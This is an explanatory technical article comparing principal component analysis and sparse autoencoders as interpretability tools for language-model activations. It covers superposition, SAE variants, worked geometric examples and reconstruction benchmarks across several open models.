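# Sparse autoencoder features and principal component analysis: targeted uses and whole-model understanding

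## What principal component analysis and sparse autoencoders do

Principal component analysis (PCA) and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) break the internal state of a neural network into parts that a person can examine one at a time. Both methods start from a large set of vectors recorded inside the network and return a list of directions, each of which may or may not correspond to something a person can name. PCA is a long-established statistical technique used in many fields besides machine learning. An SAE is a small neural network, and researchers began applying SAEs to language models in earnest around 2023. Both methods are used in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to explain a network's behaviour in terms of its internal components.

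### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer computes a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called the layer's activation for that token. In Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, each activation has 2,560 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 2,560 dimensions. A direction in this space is a vector of length one, and the dot product of an activation with a direction measures how far the activation extends in that direction.

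The simplest directions to look at are the axes of the space, one for each number. In many layers these axes are the neurons. Some neurons track one recognisable thing, but others are "polysemantic", meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. A high value on that neuron could indicate any of the four. Such neurons are common. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites work from 2020 in which neurons of a small language model responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average.

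A common working assumption is that the variables a network represents lie along directions that need not coincide with the axes. If there were no more variables than dimensions, each could have a direction at right angles to all the others. In superposition, a network stores more variables than dimensions by using directions that are only almost at right angles. High-dimensional spaces have room for a great many of these. The variables then interfere with each other, so when one is active, others appear slightly active too. This interference stays low if the variables are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

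Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that this can happen. They trained tiny networks to compress 20 artificial variables into 5 numbers and then recover them. A purely linear network kept the five most important variables and dropped the rest, much as PCA would. With a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, added to the output, the network stored more than five variables when they were sparse. It began by placing variables in opposite pairs, one pointing up an axis and the other down it. This works because the two are rarely active together, and when only one is active, the ReLU zeroes the negative value recovered for the other.

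Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, and polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for it than they seem, because training can produce them without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive contexts, each followed by a different token. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron is on for only one context and about 0.7 if it is on for two, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

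### Principal component analysis

PCA takes n activations x with mean μ and forms their covariance matrix:

C = (1/n) Σ (x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ

For activations of d numbers, the covariance matrix C is a d × d table of how each pair of coordinates varies together. The principal components are the eigenvectors of C, the unit vectors v for which C v = σ² v. The eigenvalue σ² is the variance of the activations along v, which is the average of (vᵀ(x − μ))² over the data set, where x is an activation and μ is the mean activation. The first component is the direction along which the activations vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest variance among those orthogonal to all the earlier ones.

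The eigenvalues add up to the total variance. If the total is 100 and the first three eigenvalues sum to 60, three components have an explained variance of 60 per cent. To rebuild an activation from the first k components, one starts at the mean and adds each component in proportion to the activation's coordinate along it:

x̂ = μ + Σⱼ₌₁ᵏ (vⱼᵀ(x − μ)) vⱼ

No other choice of k directions around that mean gives a smaller total squared error. Hänni, Mendel and Kozaronek (2023) note in *Decomposing Activations into Features* that computing more components leaves the earlier ones unchanged, so an analyst who is unsure how many to keep can add more without starting again.

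### Sparse autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input from an intermediate code. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) note in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* that when both halves of the network are linear and the code is shorter than the input, PCA gives the lowest reconstruction error. An SAE instead makes the code longer than the input and forces most of the code's entries to zero. The reasoning is that a body of text touches on a vast number of concepts, while any one passage contains few.

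The standard SAE computes a code z from an activation x, and then a reconstruction x̂ from the code:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is the activation value of one SAE feature. To compute it, the encoder takes the dot product of the feature's row in the encoder matrix W_enc with the shifted activation, adds the feature's offset from b_enc, and applies the ReLU, which sets negative results to zero. A feature is active when its value is positive. Its direction is the matching column of the decoder matrix W_dec. The reconstruction is the fixed vector b_dec plus the directions of the active features, each multiplied by the feature's activation value.

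Training adjusts all these weights to reduce the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

over many activations. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the activation values, multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher chooses. Raising λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Left to itself, training could dodge the penalty by shrinking the values in z and lengthening the columns of W_dec to compensate, so researchers either fix the columns at length one or include their length in the penalty. The formulation has lasted: *Latent Terms* (2026), a paper on text retrieval, defines its SAEs with the same loss.

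The penalty has an unwanted side effect, which is that it pulls every active value towards zero, including those that ought to be large. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided it with the TopK variant:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_dec))

TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then the reconstruction error alone, and the researcher sets the number of active features directly instead of tuning λ. Gao and colleagues trained a TopK SAE with 16 million features on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4. One drawback of TopK is that it uses the same number of features for every token, regardless of how much information the token carries. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) lets the number vary from token to token, and on GPT-2 and Gemma 2 activations it reconstructed better than TopK at the same average sparsity.

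### From one token to a list of features

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model at the time. The largest SAE had about 34 million features. Suppose the model is reading "The Golden Gate Bridge" and has reached the token "Bridge". The middle layer holds one activation for that token, which also carries information about the preceding words. The encoder compares this activation with all 34 million rows of W_enc, and the ReLU leaves, on average, fewer than 300 positive values per token.

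Sorting those values from largest to smallest gives a short list. According to *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the top five features on "Bridge" were:

1. a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge itself
2. one for the word "bridge" in several languages
3. one for words in phrases that involve "Golden Gate"
4. one for "Bridge" within the names of particular bridges, again across languages
5. one for the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square

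The decoder multiplies the direction of each active feature by that feature's value, then adds the results to approximate the original activation. Across many tokens, these reconstructions reproduced at least 65 per cent of the variance, so up to 35 per cent remained unexplained by the features.

The features that activate most strongly are not always the ones that affect the model's output most. Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet a sentence asking for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, then switched off the active features one at a time to see which ones the answer "Sacramento" depended on. Features for California and the Los Angeles Lakers were among the five with the largest effect on the answer, but they ranked 97th and 70th by activation strength across the prompt.

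Training produces only numbered features, so their descriptions have to come from elsewhere. A person can read the passages on which a feature is most active and look for what they share. With millions of features, researchers give this job to a language model, which is called automated interpretation. In the basic version that Peng and colleagues describe, a researcher shows a language model some texts on which the feature has high values and some on which it has low values, and asks what distinguishes the first group. To score the description, a language model marks which new texts contain the concept, and the researcher measures how well the marks agree with the feature's actual values. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also covers methods that use the model's output, listing the words that a feature's direction makes more likely.

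Scores of this kind can make a description look more accurate than it is. Gao and colleagues discuss a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "the word stop" scored well on an earlier metric because it covered every case in which the feature was active, and the metric barely penalised it for also covering many cases in which the feature was inactive.

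### The two methods side by side

| | PCA | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Number of directions | At most the number of dimensions in the activation | Whatever the researcher sets, usually many times the number of dimensions |
| Angles between directions | Always right angles | Any |
| Sign | Coordinates run both ways, and which end counts as positive is arbitrary | Values are zero or positive |
| Sparsity | Almost every component has a non-zero coordinate on every input | Few features are active on any input |
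| Fitting | A direct calculation with no settings beyond the choice of data | Gradual training from a random start, with the dictionary size and the degree of sparsity to choose |
| Labelling | Read the inputs at both ends of each component | Read the inputs with the highest values, usually with a language model's help |

These differences follow from what each method assumes. Hänni and colleagues group PCA with the methods that make most sense if a network has fewer underlying variables than dimensions, and SAEs with those that suit a network with more variables than dimensions. If two related variables lie at 60 degrees to each other, an SAE can return both directions, but PCA cannot because its components must be orthogonal. But a variable with two natural poles fits on a single principal component, while an SAE needs a feature for each pole because its feature values cannot be negative.

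Unlike PCA components, SAE features can also change when the list grows. In the Claude 3 Sonnet work, one "San Francisco" feature in the SAE with 1 million features became two in the SAE with 4 million and eleven in the largest. It isn't obvious which size, if any, gives the true list.

With the same number of coefficients per token, SAEs reconstruct activations from ordinary text much more closely than PCA does. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) set aside the first principal component and allowed each method 64 coefficients. On Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the next 64 components left 69 per cent of the remaining variation unexplained, compared with 25 per cent for a standard SAE. Letting PCA use the 64 largest coordinates for each token lowered its figure only to 59 per cent, so choosing coordinates per token explains only a small part of the gap. Close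 reconstruction does not guarantee readable directions. Gao and colleagues observe that an SAE with unlimited features could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each its own feature, and reveal no structure.

The two methods can serve different purposes within one study. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) applies both to Gemma 3 4B. It uses the first two principal components to plot the data. Because the first component may simply track the length of the activation vectors, the paper checks for this and repeats the analysis with all vectors scaled to the same length. It uses the SAE to turn each activation of 2,560 numbers into 16,384 feature values, then picks out the features most active on each class of sentence.

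The results of both methods also depend on the inputs that supply the activations. Researchers can use a broad corpus, which is a large and varied body of text collected with no particular question in mind. Bricken and colleagues, for instance, fitted their SAEs to 8 billion activations from a general text collection. Researchers can also use chosen inputs, a narrow set built so that mainly one property changes, such as polite and rude versions of the same request. The choice strongly affects PCA because PCA ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them.

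### Probes, mean differences and steering

A researcher who already knows which property to look for can use simpler supervised methods. One is the linear probe, a linear classifier trained on labelled activations, most often by logistic regression. It learns a vector w and a number b such that, for an activation x, 1/(1 + exp(−(w·x + b))) estimates the probability that the property is present. For example, a probe might learn to tell from an activation whether a name belongs to a basketball player. If it succeeds, the information can be recovered from a weighted sum of the activation's values, but the network may not use that information.

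Computing a difference-of-means direction requires labeled inputs but no training. One averages the activations on inputs with the property, averages those on inputs without it, and subtracts the second mean from the first. Elhage and colleagues mention the simplest case, a gender direction computed by subtracting the vector for "woman" from the vector for "man". The direction also includes any other systematic difference between the two sets of inputs, so the method works best when the sets are otherwise closely matched.

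Steering uses a direction to change what the model does. While the model is running, the researcher replaces the activation x with x + αd, where d is the direction and α sets the strength, and reads the output. The direction can come from any of the methods above. With an SAE, researchers usually clamp a feature to a fixed value c, which adds (c − z) times the feature's direction, where z is its current value. When Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest observed value, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. Steering matters as a test because the other evidence is correlational, and a feature may track a topic in the text without affecting anything the model writes.

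### Which tool, and how much of the model

A researcher has to decide which of these ways to obtain a direction suits the task. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are good at discovering concepts nobody has specified in advance but weaker at acting on known concepts, where probes, prompting and other simple methods tend to work better. Their distinction largely omits PCA, although PCA can also reveal structure that nobody specified. It also doesn't settle cases in which a researcher knows the general subject but not how the model represents it.

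The other decision is between depth and coverage. Depth is how thoroughly one feature's meaning, reliability and causal role have been tested. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature for Arabic script in depth. Arabic script made up 0.13 per cent of the tokens in their data, but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98 per cent of those on which its value was high. They also found that removing the feature hurt the model's predictions of Arabic text, that no single neuron was equivalent to it, and that a second model trained from a different random start had a closely matching feature.

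Coverage is how much of a network's variables, activations or behaviour an analysis accounts for. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them among the 34 million SAE features. Rare concepts were most often missing. They estimated that capturing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with around a billion working features. Such an SAE would be very expensive to train, and nobody could test that many features as carefully as the Arabic script feature was tested.

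## A constructed example with known answers

In a constructed example, we know the underlying variables, so we can check the directions that PCA or an SAE returns against them. Nobody knows these variables in advance in a real network. Two dimensions are enough to show where each method succeeds and fails, and the arithmetic is short enough to check by hand.

### Three directions in a plane

Suppose that a layer's activations have only two numbers and that the network stores three variables in them. Their directions lie at 0°, 120° and 240°:

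f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), f₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

Each input activates exactly one variable, so every activation x is one of these three points, and all three are equally likely. This is a simple case of superposition, with three variables in two dimensions.

The three points average to zero, and their covariance matrix is

C = (1/3)(f₁f₁ᵀ + f₂f₂ᵀ + f₃f₃ᵀ) = ½ I

where I is the identity matrix. The variance along a unit vector v is vᵀCv, which equals ½ whichever way v points. PCA therefore has no preferred axes here. Software will still return two perpendicular components, but small chance imbalances in the sample decide which two, and a fresh sample would give a different pair. This is the rotation ambiguity of PCA: when several directions have equal variance, the method identifies the space they span and nothing more.

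Unequal frequencies remove the ambiguity, but the components still don't match all three directions. If variable 1 is active on half of the inputs and the other two on a quarter each, the variance is 9/16 horizontally and 6/16 vertically. The first component lies along f₁. The second points straight up, 30° from f₂, and separates variable 2 from variable 3 without matching the direction of either.

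Suppose an SAE has three units of the form zᵢ = ReLU(fᵢ · x), with the directions fᵢ as its encoder rows and decoder columns and all its offsets at zero. When x = f₁, the dot products are 1, −½ and −½, and the ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0. Multiplying each direction by its unit's value and summing the results gives f₁ exactly. By symmetry, the same holds for the other two variables, so the SAE recovers every variable and reconstructs every activation.

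These weights are hand-picked, but the standard SAE loss also favours them. Decoder columns have length one, so rebuilding a point at distance 1 from the origin takes feature values that add up to at least 1. The sum is exactly 1 only when every active feature points straight at the target. No other three directions can rebuild the three points with so small a total. As usual, the penalty on feature values shrinks each active value, here from 1 to 1 − λ/2.

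Training may not reach the best solution. Hänni and colleagues describe an experiment from before mid-2023 in which researchers generated artificial activations as sparse combinations of random directions and trained an SAE on them. The learned directions closely matched the true ones if the researchers chose the dictionary size and penalty well. Researchers cannot tune those settings against the true directions in a real model, and the problem is much harder for full-scale SAEs.

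Exact recovery also requires that no two variables are active together. If variables 1 and 2 are both on, x = f₁ + f₂ and the dot products are ½, ½ and −1. The SAE identifies the right two features but gives each half its proper value. If all three variables are on, the activation is zero, and no method could distinguish that input from one in which no variable is on.

### The same variables with chosen inputs

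PCA does much better if the researcher controls the inputs. Suppose variable 1 is on for half of the inputs and off for the rest, while variables 2 and 3 are always off. The activations are then (1, 0) and (0, 0), and the covariance matrix has ¼ in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere. PCA returns f₁ as the only component with any variance. Keeping variable 2 on for every input would not change this result, because PCA subtracts the mean, which removes any constant background.

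The result depends on how well the other variables are controlled. If variable 2 turns on whenever variable 1 turns off, the activations alternate between f₁ and f₂, and the only component with variance lies along f₁ − f₂, which is 30° away from f₁. A difference-of-means direction has the same error.

Even without superposition, PCA recovers the underlying variables only if their variances happen to be favorable. Suppose a is how formal a sentence is, b is how polite it is, and the two have perpendicular directions.

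| Variances of a and b | Correlation | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | 0 | a, with variance 4 | b, with variance 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | any direction in the plane, with variance 1 | the direction perpendicular to it, also with variance 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.6 | the sum of a and b, with variance 1.6 | the difference between a and b, with variance 0.4 |
| 4 and 1 | 0.6 | 19° away from a, with variance 4.42 | 19° away from b, with variance 0.58 |

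When the two variables are uncorrelated, PCA finds them if their variances differ, but finds only the plane that contains them if their variances are equal. If both variances are 1 and the correlation is 0.6, the covariance matrix has ones on the diagonal and 0.6 off it. Multiplying it by (1, 1) gives (1.6, 1.6), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (0.4, −0.4), so the principal components are the sum and difference of the two variables. The first component runs from casual and rude to formal and polite, and accounts for 80 per cent of the variance. It summarises the data accurately, but the network in this example has no such variable.

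An SAE can use information that the covariance matrix lacks. If a and b are each on for one input in ten, independently and at the same strength, their variances are equal and PCA again finds only the plane they span. But most nonzero activations lie exactly along a or b, and two ReLU features with those directions can reconstruct every activation.

### A variable that moves round a circle

Some variables need more than one direction. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, ran Llama 3.1 8B on sentences that differed mainly in one quantity, such as the day of the week, and applied PCA to the activations. The days formed a ring, and ages, temperatures and colours formed other curved shapes. Moving an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday changed the model's output smoothly, so the shape affects what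 the model writes. Models can also represent a running count, such as the number of characters in a line, along a curve.

The simplest constructed version is a variable that moves around a unit circle, so that x = (cos θ, sin θ) with every angle θ equally likely. The mean is zero and the covariance matrix is ½ I, the same as for the three separate directions. PCA uses only the mean and the covariance, so it gives the same result for this one circular variable as for three variables that switch on and off. The result is good for the circle, because two components reconstruct every activation and a plot of the two coordinates shows the ring. The axes can sit at any angle, so neither component means much by itself.

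Now suppose that an SAE has n features spaced evenly round the circle and that only one may be active at a time. An activation at an angle δ from the nearest feature direction has a component cos δ along it, and the squared error left over is sin² δ. The worst case is halfway between two features, where δ = π/n, so the worst unexplained share is

sin²(π/n)

In the worst case, the share is 14.6 per cent with 8 features and 3.8 per cent with 16. The averages over the circle are 5.0 and 1.3 per cent. Getting the worst case below 1 per cent takes 32 features, whereas PCA describes the same variable with two numbers.

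Far fewer features are needed if two can be active at once. Four features pointing right, up, left and down reconstruct the whole circle with no error, with at most two active at any point. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish these two arrangements. An SAE "captures" a curved variable when a small fixed group of features spans the space that contains it, and "tiles" the variable when each feature responds to its own stretch. Features that tile a ring of weekdays might have clear labels such as "Wednesday", but someone reading them one at a time could miss that the days form a ring.

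The usual sparsity penalty favours tiling even where a compact solution exists. At 45°, the "right" and "up" features each need a value of 0.71, for a total of 1.41, while a dedicated feature pointing at 45° would need only 1. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) prove more generally that adding any further direction within a variable's own space lowers the loss, provided the variable is spread evenly over a sphere, the penalty is weak enough, and each input gets the best possible code. Their proof is for a penalty on the sum of feature values, so it does not cover TopK.

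Bhalla and colleagues tested TopK-style limits on artificial mixtures of known shapes in 128 dimensions, with 512 features. Compact capture was best when about four features were active per input. With fewer, the SAE split each shape among unrelated groups of features. With more, many redundant features were active at every point, which they call dilution. The SAEs they examined on language models also mixed capture and tiling. The feature values taken together still contained the shape, and in the artificial data a statistical model of which features were active together recovered the right groups without labels. They think many disappointing results with single SAE features, including unreliable steering, come from reading or changing one piece of a curved variable in isolation. That explanation fits the geometry, but simpler ones, such as a badly trained SAE or a feature with the wrong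 label, are also possible in each case.

### Variables with many dimensions

A circle needs only two dimensions, and the cost of splitting grows quickly beyond that. Dalili and Mahdavi consider a variable that fills out part of a sphere in d dimensions, where the SAE may use at most k features for it at a time. If k is smaller than d, the number of features N needed to keep the error below ε satisfies

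N ≥ C (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

where t is the length of the activation and C is a constant that does not depend on ε. For the circle, d is 2 and k is 1, so the exponent is 1 and halving the permitted error doubles the bound. For d = 16 and k = 1 the exponent is 15, and halving the error multiplies the bound by 32,768. Once k reaches d, the problem disappears, because d perpendicular directions are enough.

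They then trained TopK SAEs on artificial data to see the effect. Each activation had 768 numbers and combined four of 256 known variables with a little noise. The variables had between 1 and 16 dimensions, and the SAEs had 4,096 features. For each variable, they counted the features that supplied 90 per cent of the SAE's output within that variable's space. They did this once with 64 features active per input and once with 32.

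| Dimensions of the variable | Features used, 64 active | Features used, 32 active | Variance explained, 64 active | Variance explained, 32 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| 4 | 8.1 | 8.0 | 98.1% | 98.5% |
| 8 | 17.9 | 15.0 | 96.6% | 96.7% |
| 12 | 25.9 | 22.7 | 94.6% | 94.3% |
| 16 | 31.8 | 646.8 | 92.6% | 47.1% |

Most of the table shows about two features per dimension, as expected if every axis needs one feature for each end. The average of 31.8 features for a 16-dimensional variable is therefore close to a compact solution, although a reader of the feature list would see about 32 separate items. At the stricter setting, the average rose from 31.8 to 646.8. The SAE also explained less than half of the variation in those variables, so it failed to represent them rather than tiling them in an orderly way. The shortage of active features affected almost only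 the largest variables, while the smaller ones looked as good as before.

Dalili and Mahdavi's alternative, SASA, gives each dictionary unit a small subspace instead of a single direction, and limits the number of active groups. On the same data, it covered a 16-dimensional variable with 1.2 groups of width 16, explaining 95.6 per cent of the variance, or with 2.1 groups of width 8 at the stricter setting, explaining 83.0 per cent. It did worse than TopK on one-dimensional variables, explaining 91.6 per cent of the variance at the stricter setting, compared with 99.6 per cent for TopK.

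The trade-off also appeared in GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019. The researchers picked out the units that best detected a family of words, such as the weekdays, and used their values to predict which member was present. One SASA group gave 86.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 68.9 per cent for up to six features from the best ordinary SAE. But SASA preserved the model's predictions slightly less well, and automated descriptions of its groups were less accurate, at 83.2 per cent against 86.3 to 88.4 per cent for the ordinary SAEs. Dalili and Mahdavi also acknowledge that finding a variable's subspace does not provide meaningful axes within it. Each group therefore has the same rotation ambiguity as PCA.

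### What each SAE design assumes

In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue that every SAE design assumes a certain geometry of concepts and will miss concepts that are laid out differently. Circles and large subspaces are two examples of this mismatch. They call the set of activations on which a feature is active its receptive field. For a feature to track one concept, its receptive field has to contain that concept's activations and exclude the others.

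A ReLU feature is active wherever a weighted sum exceeds a threshold, so its receptive field is everything on one side of a flat boundary. In the three-direction example, the feature for f₁ covers the half of the plane within 90° of f₁, and the other two directions fall outside it. If a fourth variable produced activations near the middle of the triangle formed by the three points, no ReLU feature could be active on that variable alone, because any half-plane that contains the middle also contains at least one corner. JumpReLU, a variant that sets values below a learned threshold to zero, has the same limitation.

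In a TopK SAE with k = 1, the three features instead divide the plane into three wedges of 120°. This design assumes that concepts differ in angle, so two concepts at different distances along the same line would share a wedge. It also assumes that all concepts need the same number of features.

Hindupur and colleagues tested both predictions on artificial clusters of points, with each cluster standing for a concept. In two dimensions, they scored features by F1, which reaches 1 when a feature is active on all of a concept's points and no others. ReLU and JumpReLU features scored 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but no more than 0.5 on a cluster that a straight line could not separate. TopK features had middling scores on both. In 128 dimensions, they used five clusters whose own dimensions ranged from 6 to 126. TopK explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance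 only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension. The other designs adjusted the number of active features and explained more than 80 per cent in nearly all settings.

Their own design, SpaDE, measures how far an activation is from a set of learned reference points and lets the number of active features vary. It scored 1 on both of the two-dimensional clusters, although the researchers built it with these two difficulties in mind. They present it as an example of matching the design to the data, not as the best SAE for every purpose, because it makes its own assumption that distance separates concepts. Their tests also cover only concepts that never occur together, whereas concepts in text usually do. In a companion article, *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025), they conclude that comparing SAEs by reconstruction error at a given sparsity, as is standard, does not show which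 concepts each one can find.

### A network that draws animals

All of these examples stipulate the underlying variables. A thought experiment shows how much this stipulation matters. Suppose a network draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers convert the request into fifty numbers that describe the animal, such as its furriness, size and tail length. The remaining layers turn those numbers into shapes without using the concept "giraffe".

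A researcher now trains a large SAE on activations from the second half, using requests for many different animals. Animals are sparse in this data because each request names only one, whereas the network nearly always uses all fifty numbers. The SAE may well return a feature for giraffes, another for elephants and, with a larger dictionary, one for fat giraffes. These features would have clear labels and reconstruct the activations well, but they would be a poor guide to how the network draws. For example, the network would draw a unicorn if the researcher set the fifty numbers appropriately by hand, even if the training data had no unicorns, and a dictionary of known animals would not show this.

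PCA would do better here because it would show that the activations vary in just fifty dimensions. But size, furriness and tail length are correlated among real animals, so PCA's components would probably be blends of them, like the sum and difference of formality and politeness.

Unlike the drawing network, a language model does many jobs. It may use one dense set of variables for drawing animals, another for Latin grammar and another for computer code, but any one passage needs only a few of these sets. Variables that are dense within a task are then sparse across all text. An SAE also has a limited number of features to share among the tasks, so it may do better using fifty for the animal attributes than a thousand for individual animals. Both points make SAEs more reasonable for a language model than for the drawing network, though they don't guarantee that an SAE will learn the attributes.

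In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, Bushnaq makes a related argument that allows both descriptions to be right. The argument concerns an imagined language model with a thousand animal directions inside a space of fifty attribute dimensions. Some circuits (parts of the network that carry out a particular computation) use the animal directions to look up facts about elephants or parrots. Others use the attributes, for instance to infer that a furry animal may trouble people with allergies. The activation equals a weighted sum of animal directions and also a weighted sum of attribute directions. Adding the two sums gives twice the activation, so a dictionary cannot contain both sets at their true values. A circuit that uses size appears to have a thousand small connections in a dictionary of animals, and a circuit that stores a fact about cats appears to have fifty in a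 dictionary of attributes.

One critic replied that the animals in this example are only common combinations of attributes, which makes the attributes the real units. Bushnaq answered that dedicated circuits read those particular combinations, and that describing them only by their attributes would make the circuits very hard to recognise. The three directions in the plane are ambiguous in the same way. If a later layer reads f₁, the SAE's list is the useful one. If it reads the vertical coordinate, which equals (√3/2)(z₂ − z₃), the SAE has split one variable between two features. The activations are identical in both cases, so no method that uses only activations can distinguish them. Bushnaq therefore suggests starting from the network's weights and computations, and inferring the variables from the directions that its circuits read and write.

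## Describing activations from ordinary text

A researcher with no specific question yet may still want a general description of a layer, meaning a list of directions that accounts for its activations on ordinary text. PCA and SAEs can both produce such a list from a broad corpus, and SAEs reconstruct the activations better. It is harder to establish whether SAE directions are also easier to interpret or more useful, because even SAEs whose directions have stayed close to their random initialization score highly on several of the usual tests.

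### Reconstruction with 64 coefficients

The earlier figures for Llama 3.1 8B come from *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, which compares SAEs with PCA on nine open models released between 2019 and 2024. For each model, the researchers recorded middle-layer activations on Wikipedia articles. They trained a TopK SAE with four times as many features as the activation has dimensions, and let 64 features be active per token. They also limited PCA to 64 coefficients per token, using either the same 64 components for every token (fixed PCA) or the 64 with the largest squared coefficients on that token (adaptive PCA).

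The researchers left the first principal component out of the scoring because it would have hidden almost everything else. In many language models, a few coordinates take enormous values at a few token positions, often the first token of a text. These "massive activations" depend little on what the text says, and they put most of the variance along a single direction. The overall unexplained share of the variance, U, is a weighted average:

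U = w U₁ + (1 − w) U_rest

Here w is the first component's share of the variance, U₁ is the unexplained share along that component, and U_rest is the unexplained share in all other directions. In Qwen-2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, w is 0.9989. The SAE reproduced the first component almost exactly and left 33 per cent of the variance in the other directions unexplained, which is only 0.04 per cent of the total variance. PCA with a single component would leave 0.11 per cent of the total unexplained, so both methods would look nearly perfect by this measure.

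The table gives the unexplained share outside the first component, with the models in order of size of activation.

| Model | Numbers per activation | Fixed PCA | Adaptive PCA | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 34% | 21% | 12% |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 44% | 30% | 15% |
| GPT-2 | 768 | 54% | 36% | 14% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 66% | 53% | 23% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 52% | 43% | 21% |
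| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3,584 | 59% | 47% | 32% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3,584 | 52% | 44% | 21% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 74% | 64% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 69% | 59% | 25% |

The SAE left the smallest share unexplained in every model. Part of its lead comes from choosing directions separately for each token, which adaptive PCA also does. On Gemma-2-2B, choosing principal components per token lowers the unexplained share from 52 to 43 per cent, and replacing them with the SAE's dictionary lowers it to 21 per cent. Choosing per token therefore accounts for just under a third of the gap between PCA and the SAE. That fraction ranges from 23 per cent in Pythia-6.9B to 57 per cent in Pythia-70M, both from a family of models that the research group EleutherAI released for experiments. PCA does best on Pythia-70M partly because 64 components are an eighth of that model's dimensions, compared with a sixty-fourth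 in the two models whose activations have the most dimensions.

The SAE also has four times as many directions, but their number matters less than which directions it learns. In a separate experiment on GPT-2, halving the number of SAE directions raised the unexplained share only from 15 to 18 per cent, still far below the 36 per cent for adaptive PCA.

Two details of the comparison could have biased it in opposite directions. First, the scores come from activations in the training set, which could favour the SAE because it has millions of adjustable weights. But the Gemma-2-2B SAE left 20.8 per cent unexplained on unseen articles, almost the same as the 20.7 per cent on its training data. Second, the comparison favours PCA because the SAE had to cover the first component with its 64 features, while PCA could use that component without counting it towards its total. When the researchers removed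 the first component before training and added it back afterwards, the unexplained share for Qwen fell from 32 to 21 per cent. The other models improved by 1.3 percentage points or less.

This modified SAE is a hybrid in which PCA handles the one dominant direction and the SAE handles the rest. It also disturbed Qwen less: replacing the real activations with the hybrid's reconstructions raised the model's average prediction loss by 0.065, compared with 0.115 for the standard SAE's.

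Simpler methods than SAEs can also reconstruct activations well. K-means clustering sorts the activations into a fixed number of groups and replaces each one with its group's average, so a single label describes each token. In an informal experiment on Pythia-70M, with as many clusters as the SAEs had features, k-means explained 72 to 87 per cent of the variance. Basic SAEs did similarly, while better ones often explained more than 90 per cent. A quick replication on GPT-2 gave about 87 per cent for k-means and 95 per cent for an SAE with 32 active features.

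The experimenter concluded that the result counts neither for nor against SAEs. The scores include the first principal component, which accounts for 82 per cent of the variance in Pythia-70M's middle layer on Wikipedia text, so much of the variance the clusters explain may lie along that one direction.

### Can anyone read the directions?

In the summer of 2023, researchers made an early comparison of readability while testing the SAE approach, which they called "sparse coding", on Pythia-70M. They used OpenAI's automated interpretation method, in which GPT-4 wrote a description of each direction and GPT-3.5 used it to predict the direction's value on every token of new text fragments. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual values. One SAE feature scored 0.38 with the description "the dollar sign symbol". It would probably have scored higher with a broader description,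 because the feature was also active on pound and euro signs.

On one layer's neurons, the SAE features scored higher than PCA components, ICA components, random directions and the neurons themselves. (ICA is independent component analysis, another way to find directions.) About the first 30 of the 2,048 principal components were highly interpretable, but the rest were no easier to interpret than neurons. This is likely because the later components have similar variances, which leads to the rotation ambiguity from the constructed example.

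The researchers checked whether the SAE features did better only because they have a threshold, which removes weak and noisy values. Giving random directions a similar threshold didn't noticeably help them, and SAE features without their thresholds still had a higher combined score than random directions and neurons.

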